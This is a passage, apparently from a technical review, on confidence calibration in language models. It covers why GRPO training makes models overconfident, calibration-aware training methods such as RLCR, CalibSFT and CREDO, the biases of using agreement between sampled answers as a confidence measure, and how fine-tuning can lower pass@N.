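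The model makes several forecasts for each question, and GRPO scores them all against the same outcome. Suppose the event happens with probability p. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if it happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ those if it doesn't. For a large group, the expected advantage of a forecast f is approximately

p · (log f − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (log(1 − f) − μ₀)/σ₀

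The best forecast is f = p without the divisions. The divisions give the two outcomes weights of p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀, which shifts the best forecast towards the outcome with the smaller standard deviation.

If p = 0.7 and the forecasts cluster tightly around 0.7, small differences between them change log(1 − f) about 2.3 times as much as log f, because 0.7/0.3 = 2.3. So σ₀ is about 2.3 times σ₁, and the division shrinks the penalty for overestimating the event more than it shrinks the reward. The forecast with the highest expected advantage is therefore 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. If the forecasts move there, the imbalance grows and the favoured forecast becomes 0.93, then 0.97. Forecasts drift towards 100% for any event with a probability above one half, and towards 0% for any event below it. The same calculation shows this drift with a Brier reward.

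Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a minimal model that chose one of 99 probabilities for each of 20 categories of question. Each category's true rate was a random number between 0 and 1.

| Algorithm | Invented data, ECE | Invented data, AUROC | Gene experiments, ECE | Gene experiments, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
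| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO and PPO are other reinforcement learning algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. On the invented data, the model trained with GRPO learned to forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. The true rates in the upper half average about 75%, so a forecast of 99% is 24 points too high, which matches the ECE of 0.239. The results followed the same pattern in the second test, where Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a cell. Accuracy with a 50% cut-off was almost the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

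Of the experiments supporting the three arguments, this one gives the cleanest causal evidence, because removing one operation removed nearly all the miscalibration. But it doesn't explain the rise in Qwen3-8B's token probabilities. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the division multiplies every advantage for a question by the same number, so it changes how much each question counts but not which answers to that question the update favours. Wang, Lou and colleagues also removed the division from their version of GRPO, and the ranking of answers still got worse.

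### A reward for accurate confidence

If models are overconfident because rewards ignore confidence, adding confidence to the reward should help. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple way to do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence c with each answer, and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

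R = z − (c − z)²

Suppose the answer is right with probability p. The expected penalty is (p − c)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (p − c)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − c)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² increases with p, the model still gains by giving answers that are more likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

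This reward also makes the value of a guess depend on the stated confidence. If the model has a 20% chance of being right and states 20%, it earns 0.04 on average. If it states 95%, it earns 0.04 − 0.75², or about −0.52. A guess is therefore not penalized on average if the stated confidence matches the chance of being right.

Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score under the Brier penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Even with the correctness term, replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would sometimes reward deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 10% chance of being right would earn at most −0.23 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

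RLCR may still affect how a model learns to solve hard problems. Under a plain correctness reward, raising the probability of a correct answer by 10 points always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under RLCR with accurate confidence, going from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, and going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The incentive to improve is therefore weaker on problems the model rarely solves, which could reduce accuracy.

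### Gains and costs of calibration rewards

Ma and colleagues propose another reason why training produces overconfidence. They prove that if correct reasoning chains tend to have higher confidence than incorrect ones, an update that raises an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with one that reduces its calibration error. This is because moving probability towards correct chains also raises average confidence.

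But the proof's method for reducing the error assumes that accuracy is fixed. If right chains have an average confidence of 95% and wrong ones 85%, moving 10 points of probability from wrong to right chains raises accuracy by 10 points and mean confidence by only 1, so the overconfidence gap shrinks by 9 points. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, this kind of shift can never raise mean confidence by more than it raises accuracy. The conflict is therefore not inevitable, although training for both goals together may still be difficult in practice.

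Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the stated confidence tokens only for how accurate the confidence is. The target for the confidence combines whether that answer was right with the share of the group's answers that were right.

The table gives accuracy and ECE for Qwen3-8B after plain RLVR, RLCR and DCPO, on the kind of question used in training.

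| Study | Questions | Plain RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT | Mathematics | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| Lee and Lee | Mathematics | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | not tested |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues | Programming | 58.1%, 0.182 | 55.3%, 0.075 | 57.6%, 0.153 |

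RLCR reduced calibration error in all five tests. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.2. The accuracy loss was larger for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that Lee and Lee tested. Its accuracy was 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with plain RLVR, while ECE fell only from 0.35 to 0.29.

Some of the reported drop in score under RLCR may come from asking the model to state its confidence. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the plain GRPO model scored 60.4% when confidence was read from token probabilities and 57.4% when the model had to state it. RLCR scored less than one point below the second figure.

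DCPO's results are less consistent. It had the lowest calibration error in its own paper and in CalibSFT's mathematics tests, but it did no better than plain RLVR in Fan and colleagues' mathematics tests. One possible reason is that DCPO penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, which is not strictly proper. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, the model can't tell which ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then about 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. Stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24 and stating 80% gives 0.20, so the reward would favour an overconfident answer.

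### Models that never try low confidence

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the outputs a model samples. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled the stated confidence of three open models on mathematics problems before any calibration training. Each model stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of its answers, and wrong answers also clustered at high confidence.

They show that training updates each confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it. If a model states 40% in one answer out of a thousand, that value gets almost no feedback, even when it would be the right one. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve. The trained model's mean confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

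Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The training data include equal numbers of answers at each target value, so training covers the whole range. The model learns confidence from every answer but reasoning only from the correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning can cause overconfidence, as a later section explains, but here the targets include low values.

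Starting RLCR from this model cut ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086, raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863, and raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%. CalibSFT also reduced ECE for the four other calibration methods tested, including DCPO. These gains support the view that a lack of low-confidence examples limits how well calibration rewards work, but they require 50 extra answers per training question.

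### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues argue that stating confidence as a written number causes problems of its own. The models they trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO effectively used fewer than ten different values, so many right and wrong answers had the same confidence. Averaging over all the digits the plain GRPO model might have written raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, because the model's output probabilities contained more information than the single number it wrote.

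CREDO reserves one token for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the high token divided by the total probability of the two, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. Training can adjust this value directly to reduce its squared error, whereas RLCR has to try different numbers to find which get better rewards.

CREDO also trains the answers with more weight on wrong answers given with high confidence and right answers given with low confidence than on answers whose confidence matched the result.

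Averaged over three training runs, CREDO reached 75.2% accuracy on mathematics with an ECE of 0.103 and an AUROC of 0.933. On programming it reached 60.0% with an ECE of 0.064. These accuracies were 4.6 and 1.9 points higher than plain GRPO's. The extra weight on surprises seems to explain much of the improvement in accuracy. In a single run without it, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% on mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% on programming.

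A simpler method did almost as well as CREDO on mathematics. Fan and colleagues trained a separate predictor of correctness on top of a plain GRPO model, leaving the reward for answers unchanged. The predictor had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.094 and 0.933 for CREDO in the same run. RLVR had therefore not destroyed the information needed for good calibration. The predictor was clearly worse on programming, with an ECE of 0.125 compared with CREDO's 0.052.

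Ma and colleagues concluded that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations so much that a predictor added afterwards can't repair calibration. Their predictor had an AUROC of only 0.575, but it used statistics about token probabilities, so its failure doesn't show what information the model's activations contain.

### Rewarding a better ranking

Wang, Lou and colleagues changed how training credits answers, without requiring the model to state its confidence. GRPO gives every correct answer to a question the same advantage. Their method, CAPO, gives a correct answer more credit if the model assigned it a lower probability than the wrong answers, and penalizes a wrong answer more if the model assigned it a high probability.

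CAPO compares each right answer with each wrong one by their average log-probability per token. In the setting for the larger model, a pair gets a weight of 0.73 if the right answer's average is 0.5 lower than the wrong one's and 0.27 if it is 0.5 higher, so training concentrates on pairs where the wrong answer has the higher average. CAPO also ignores right answers to which the original model gave a very low probability, which may be lucky, and wrong answers to which it gave a very high probability, which may contain one small slip. Without this filter, accuracy stagnated or fell.

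On AIME 2025, the probability that a right answer ranked above a wrong answer to the same question was 0.79 for a seven-billion-parameter model trained with CAPO and 0.54 for one trained with GRPO. For a smaller model, the figures were 0.78 and 0.63. CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. These results show that training can improve accuracy without harming the ranking of answers. However, CAPO does not aim to make confidence match accuracy, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

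### Transfer to new subjects

A model that learns to state accurate confidence on mathematics may not do so in other domains. Fan and colleagues tested this by training models on mathematics or programming and evaluating them on both. The table gives the ECE.

| Method | Mathematics, trained on mathematics | Mathematics, trained on programming | Programming, trained on programming | Programming, trained on mathematics |
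|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.199 | 0.335 | 0.182 | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.228 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.153 | 0.330 |
| CREDO | 0.103 | 0.117 | 0.064 | 0.138 |

The calibration that RLCR and CREDO learned on programming carried over quite well to mathematics. When they were trained on mathematics and tested on programming, RLCR's calibration error tripled and CREDO's doubled, though both stayed below GRPO's. DCPO, also trained on mathematics, was slightly worse calibrated on programming than GRPO.

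Factual questions are further from the training data. In the CalibSFT tests, a model trained with RLCR on mathematics had an ECE of 0.312 on eight other question sets, mostly factual, compared with 0.515 after plain RLVR. Its AUROC was 0.694, only slightly above the original model's 0.657. Much of the improvement came from stating lower confidence rather than from recognising errors.

On these questions, the RLCR model's stated confidence scored worse than a constant forecast would have. The model was right 44.0% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.311 (lower is better). If it had stated 44% for every answer, it would have scored 0.246. Starting from CalibSFT improved the score to 0.232, slightly better than the 0.248 that a constant forecast would have achieved at that model's accuracy.

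Lee and Lee found much the same on six other sets of questions. Their method, RL-ARC, has the model also rate its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises high ratings when the answer is wrong. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC scored 0.23 and RLCR 0.26, while a constant forecast would have scored about 0.25. With Qwen2.5-7B, both methods did worse than a constant, at 0.26 and 0.28. Choosing the right constant requires some marked answers from the new subject, so these models still have an advantage when none exist. When they do exist, a simple correction fitted to them could improve calibration as much as the special training did.

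## Agreement between samples as a measure of confidence

Agreement between samples needs no special training or graded answers, so anyone who can run a model several times can measure it. As a measure of confidence, it is too high on average with few runs, and with many runs it approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives answer A on 50% of its runs, B on 30% and C on 20%. A user takes a majority vote over N runs, breaking ties at random, and uses the agreement between runs as a measure of confidence.

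Suppose each independent run gives one of three answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer. After one run, agreement is always 1. Two runs match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 and otherwise have an agreement of ½, so average agreement is 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × ½ = 0.69. Three runs all match 16% of the time, split two to one 66% of the time and all differ 18% of the time, so average agreement is 0.16 × 1 + 0.66 × ⅔ + 0.18 × ⅓ = 0.66.

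| Runs (N) | Winner's average share | Vote accuracy if A is correct | Vote accuracy if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.560 | 0.276 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.613 | 0.258 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.715 | 0.212 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The winning answer's share is too high at first because the user picks the winner from the same runs used to calculate its share. An answer is more likely to win when it happens to come up more often than usual. The share of an answer picked in advance doesn't have this bias. If the user had decided to track A before looking, its share after two runs would be 1 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 0 a quarter of the time, which averages to A's true rate of 0.5.

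The vote's accuracy depends on which answer is correct. If A is correct, accuracy rises towards 1 as agreement falls towards 0.5, so agreement is overconfident at first and underconfident later. If B is correct, extra runs make the vote less accurate, and agreement stays overconfident regardless of the number of runs. More runs therefore remove the sampling bias but do not calibrate agreement on any one question. Over many questions where agreement settles at 0.5, it is calibrated only if the leading answer is correct on half of them.

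### How large the bias is

Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, works out the bias for questions with two possible answers. It is never negative, is largest when the two answers are equally likely, and is at most 1/√(2πN) for N runs. This limit is 12.6 percentage points at ten runs and 4.0 at a hundred, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

The bias is much smaller when one answer is far more likely than the others. With two runs, agreement averages 0.91 if one answer has a probability of 0.9, which is one percentage point too high, but 0.75 if two answers each have a probability of 0.5, which is 25 points too high. A small sample therefore misleads most when the model's answers are evenly split. The bias can exceed Nowak's limit on questions with many possible answers. If a model had a hundred equally likely answers, agreement after ten runs would be at least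 0.1, ten times the true probability of 0.01.

Other measures based on repeated sampling have the same problem. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, so a low value suggests confidence. In the worked example the true entropy is 1.03, but the usual estimate averages 0.43 from two runs and 0.62 from three. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirmed on real model outputs that the usual estimate is too low at practical sample sizes. It also found that estimating how many distinct meanings the model could produce can detect wrong answers better than estimating entropy. *SENECA* (2026) corrects the entropy estimate for answers that have not yet appeared, and was more accurate than existing estimators on small samples in simulations with 72 distributions.

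### Voting converges on the leading answer

The last column of the table is a case of a general result. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, show that majority voting converges exponentially fast on the model's most probable answer, whether it is right or wrong. Let p_w be the probability of a wrong answer that leads, and p_c the probability of the correct one. Then

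P(vote is correct) ≤ [1 − (√p_w − √p_c)²]^N

The correct answer can win only if it appears at least as often as the wrong one. For any t above 1, the probability that it does is at most the average of t raised to the power of the correct answer's lead over the wrong one. Since runs are independent, this average is (1 − p_w − p_c + p_c·t + p_w/t)^N. Setting t = √(p_w/p_c) minimizes it and gives the bound.

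If each run gives answer A with probability 0.5 and answer B with probability 0.3, the chance that B wins the vote after N runs is at most about 0.975^N. For a hundred runs, this bound is 7.6%, while the actual chance is about 1%. When the most probable answer is correct, the same kind of bound applies to the chance of a wrong vote, which shrinks exponentially as the number of runs grows.

Li and Long ran each of two models nine times on every problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of problems with GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems. On about another 21%, the right answer never appeared, so no method of counting votes could have selected it.

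These shares would probably be lower for newer models with higher token limits. Li and Long capped each run at 1,024 tokens. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) allowed 32,768 and found that open models such as Qwen3-8B solved between 84% and 96% of the same problems on a single run.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a correct answer on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. Voting lowered that chance on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the chance of a correct answer rose a great deal on a few questions. Convergence would produce this pattern in a model that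 is usually wrong. In the worked example, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer by up to 30 points if B is correct and raises it by up to 50 if A is.

### When wrong answers agree

A correct answer can win a vote with well under half the runs if the wrong runs give many different answers. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 stored runs, eight of them correct. A vote among nine runs drawn at random is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong runs all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they give 12 different answers. A record of which runs were correct is therefore not enough to work out how well voting would do.

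Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If n runs on a question are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the chance that two of those runs match is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the same model in both modes. Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five question sets. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, C was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. Many of the individual differences were uncertain, but the pattern also held in all nine usable comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

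Reasoning therefore makes wrong majorities look more convincing, but also makes them less common. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where using eight runs instead of one cut the error rate by about a quarter, both with and without reasoning.

High agreement also doesn't show which model to trust. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement of the models tested, at 0.89 over 50 runs. But its agreement had the weakest relationship with correctness, and it was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

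### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Agreement counts every run equally, although a model may state 60% confidence in one and 99% in another. Del and colleagues tested whether combining agreement with stated confidence would help. They ran three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model) on 17 sets of questions. When they used several runs, they took the majority answer and averaged the confidence stated in the runs that gave it. Their combined score is half that average plus half the agreement.

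The table gives AUROC, averaged over the models and question sets in each field.

| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
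| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In every field, two runs with the combined score did better than eight runs with either signal alone. Going from two runs to eight added only about two to four points.

Agreement is a coarse measure at N = 2 because it can only be 0.5 or 1. Its AUROC of 0.706 in mathematics means that pairs matched about 41 percentage points more often when the chosen answer was right than when it was wrong. Agreement can't rank answers within the matching pairs, but stated confidence can. In the combined score, a match adds 0.25, as much as a 50-point rise in stated confidence. The score therefore ranks answers mostly by whether the runs matched, then by the model's stated confidence. Del and colleagues got nearly the same results across a wide range of weights.

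Much of the average gain in mathematics comes from the smallest of the three question sets, which has only 60 problems, from the AIME competitions. Moving from one stated confidence to the two-run combination raised AUROC by 23 points on AIME but by only 7 and 9 points on the two larger sets. Without AIME, the average gain would be about 8 points, close to the 6 points in the other fields.

Agreement was much better than stated confidence on AIME but worse on the other two mathematics sets. Eight runs using the better signal for each set would have scored 0.900, 0.849 and 0.775 on the three sets, compared with 0.895, 0.855 and 0.777 for two runs with both signals combined. Combining the signals did about as well with a quarter of the runs, and the user did not have to know which signal to trust.

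AUROC does not measure calibration, and the combined score has the same small-sample bias as agreement. Suppose the model in the worked example states 95% on every run. With two runs, the combined score averages ½ × 0.69 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.82, although the vote is right at most half the time. A user who wanted a probability would have to recalibrate the score on answers marked right or wrong.

Del and colleagues also drew their samples from a pool of only ten runs per question. Averaging over many draws is a sound way to estimate performance at a given N, but any two draws of eight from ten share at least six runs, so the results at N = 8 look more precise than they are. Drawing all ten every time would have reduced the apparent sampling error to zero.

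### Other ways to combine signals

Combining agreement with other signals does not always help. On MATH-500, Althoubi fitted a formula that combined agreement with five other signals, including token probability, response length and the number of hedging words. On the four other question sets, the formula's average AUROC was no better than that of agreement alone. Stated confidence was not among the signals, so this doesn't contradict the result of Del and colleagues, but it does suggest that adding more signals is not enough by itself. A high probability for the answer's tokens counted in favour of Qwen3-8B's answer with reasoning switched off, but against it with reasoning on.

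A vote can also weight each run by its confidence. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) explains why this can be safer than picking the run with the best score. Correct runs tend to agree on an answer while errors scatter, so a vote cancels many errors. A method that picks one run becomes more likely to choose an outlier with a misleadingly high score as the number of runs grows.

The gains from weighting are small, however. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight models or modes on five question sets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

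Discarding runs changes the result more often. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) scored runs by their least confident stretch of text, kept the top 10% and took a weighted vote among them. Accuracy rose by up to 9.4 points in 12 of 20 tests and fell by up to 4.7 points in the other eight. The average gain was 1.2 points. The losses came from problems where the model's most confident runs shared a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% was safer but gained only 0.2 points on average.

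### How many runs are enough

The number of runs a user needs depends on what the agreement figure is for. Two may be enough to rank answers, if the user also has the model's stated confidence. Estimating a probability takes more runs. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) recommends 10 to 20 for questions about medical images. In its experiments, calibration error and AUROC both improved with more runs, but going from 20 to 100 made little difference.

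That recommendation is probably too low for calibration, because the simulation behind it leaves out the bias described above. Byun and colleagues took the winning answer's share in a large sample, then simulated how often that same answer would appear in a smaller one, which fixes the winner in advance. In the worked example, their method gives an average confidence of 0.5 at N = 3, while a user who had only three runs would see 0.66. At N = 1, their simulated confidence is sometimes 0, but real agreement is always 1, so it cannot rank answers.

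Even with enough runs for a stable estimate, agreement may overstate a model's accuracy. Byun and colleagues ran eight models 20 times per question and found that average agreement was 19 to 34 percentage points higher than accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, averaged 95% agreement and 65% accuracy. More runs would hardly narrow these gaps, because they come mainly from wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

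Reliably identifying the model's leading answer can take far more runs. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers. In the worked example the gap is 0.2, and A has a 95% chance of beating B after about 50 runs. If the probabilities were 0.41 and 0.39, it would take about 5,400. Ota and colleagues stress that such a guarantee applies only to which answer is leading, not to whether that answer is correct. Resolving a near tie may not be worth so many runs, and a later section covers rules for when to stop.

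Researchers measuring a model's average agreement over a whole subject must choose between more questions and more runs on each. For two-answer questions and a total of 1,000 runs, Nowak's formula gives about 20 questions with 50 runs each. The formula is designed for the worst case, in which the model is evenly split on every question. If the model usually favours one answer strongly, the bias is small and it would be better to spread the runs over more questions.

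Sample size also affects how much confidence a given share deserves. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers votes between two options by independent advisers who are each right with a known probability p. If the winning side is ahead by d votes, it is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

With p = 0.7, a vote of 8 to 6 is right 84.5% of the time, and so is a vote of 2 to 0, because only the margin matters and not the share (57% and 100%). This assumes that p is the same for every question and that the user knows it. With a language model, an 8–6 split suggests that the model is close to undecided on that question. If every value of p is equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate of the chance that the next run will match the leader is (k + 1)/(N + 2), where k is the leader's number of votes and N is the total. That is 0.56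 for 8–6, 0.75 for 2–0 and 0.95 for 20–0. This estimates only what the model will answer next, not whether that answer is right.

### Learning from pairs of runs

A second run can measure confidence without bias if the first run isn't counted as agreeing with itself. The chance that the second run matches the first run's answer is exactly the probability that the model gives that answer. In the worked example, two runs match 38% of the time, but ordinary agreement averages 69% because it also counts the first answer as a match with itself.

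Comparing two runs on one question gives little information about confidence, since the result is always 1 or 0. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, therefore pool the results of many questions. They fit a curve that shows how often the second run matches the first at each value of an existing score, such as token probability. If answers with a token probability near 0.9 match 60% of the time, a new answer with that score gets a confidence of 60%. Fitting the curve takes as few as two runs per question and no graded answers, and a new question then needs only one run. A second version learns its own score from the model's activations.

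The researchers tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and question set. For each combination, they used 400 questions to fit the method and 600 to test it.

| Method | Runs per new question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1, plus a rating | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
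| Token probability, fitted to matches | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Learned score, fitted to matches | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 runs | 101 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

The fitted methods had a slightly lower ECE than agreement over a hundred runs, but they were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their overconfidence gap should be about the same as that of agreement, because they are fitted to reproduce its average level. Their ECE can still be lower because they give similar confidence to questions with very different agreement, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. The Brier score, which doesn't allow that cancellation, was better for the hundred runs.

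How well agreement between samples predicts correctness depends on the subject. Agreement across 100 runs had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 in mathematics, about as low as a method trained on marked answers, but 0.144 on factual questions. A calibration curve fitted to one set of questions also may not suit another. When Zollo and colleagues fitted a correction to token probabilities on one mathematics set and tested it on another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for the uncorrected probabilities. The learned score did slightly better than the uncorrected probabilities, at 0.095.

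## Why overconfidence limits the gain from repeated attempts

When software can check answers, for example by verifying a formal proof or running a program against tests, the relevant measure is pass@N, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and that answer is wrong, it wastes most of its attempts repeating the answer. Overconfidence here means that the model gives its most probable answer more probability than is best for N attempts, regardless of how confident it says it is.

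### The best sampling probabilities

Suppose a model can narrow every question in a large set down to two candidate answers. The first is correct on 80% of the questions and the second on the other 20%, and the model can't tell which kind of question it faces. On each run it gives the first answer with probability q. The runs all fail if the correct candidate never appears, so

pass@N = 1 − 0.8(1 − q)^N − 0.2q^N

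With one run this equals 0.2 + 0.6q, so the best choice is q = 1. For larger N, setting the derivative to zero gives

(q / (1 − q))^(N−1) = 4

The best q is 0.8 at N = 2, 0.59 at N = 5 and about 0.54 at N = 10.

| Probability of first answer (q) | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@10 | Runs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | Never reached |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.804 | 0.819 | 299 |
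| 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.979 | 14 |
| 0.54 | 0.524 | 0.772 | 0.999 | 7 |

Calibrated sampling would give the first answer on 80% of runs, to match its chance of being correct. This rate is best only when N = 2, and only because there are two candidates. With three candidates that are correct 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the best sampling probabilities for two runs are about 61%, 35% and 3%.

Varying its answers doesn't have to make the model's stated confidence less accurate. The model could give the first answer on 54% of runs and still state 80% confidence whenever it gives that answer. The best q also depends on the runs being independent. A user who could ask for two different answers would need only two attempts to be sure of success.

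### Fine-tuning that lowers pass@N

Ordinary fine-tuning can move a model away from the output distribution that works best over many attempts. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce known answers, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, in this way on MATH, a set of competition problems, using 12,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. The model had to answer without a chain of reasoning.

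| Passes through the training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training improved the model's results with one attempt but made them much worse with hundreds. The same happened with a 70-billion-parameter version, whose pass@1 rose from 5.9% to 7.9% over the four passes while its pass@256 fell from 68.8% to 44.2%.

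Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@N if it raises the chance of success per attempt, p, on some questions and lowers it on others. On a single question, pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so it rises whenever p does. Chen and colleagues give an example with two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, so it scores 50% for any N. Another has a 10% chance of solving each problem per attempt, so it scores 10% with one attempt but overtakes the first model at seven.

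The fine-tuned Llama model came to resemble the first of these. If its chance of success had been 7.4% on every test problem, it would have solved practically all of them with 256 attempts at each. It solved fewer than half, so its successes must have been concentrated on a minority of the problems.

Chen and colleagues also measured the probability of the answer the model gives when it picks the most likely token at every step. This probability rose with each pass through the data, and by the end only a small portion of the high-confidence answers were correct.

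### Bounds on the best confidence

Chen and colleagues prove two bounds on how much probability a model should give its leading answer, assuming that answers with higher probability are at least as likely to be correct as those with lower probability. The upper bound depends on how often the leading answer is correct and how often the correct answer is among the top few. It falls as the number of attempts grows, so a model with many attempts must spread its probability over more answers. The lower bound depends on how often each of the top two answers is correct. It is 100% for one attempt and also falls with more attempts, so a model with few attempts should concentrate its probability on the leading answer.

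In one plotted case, the leading answer is correct half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The bounds put the best probability to assign to the leading answer between 60% and 67% at N = 2, and between 37% and 52% at N = 10. In the two-answer example above, the upper bound equals the exact optimum.

### The role of easy problems

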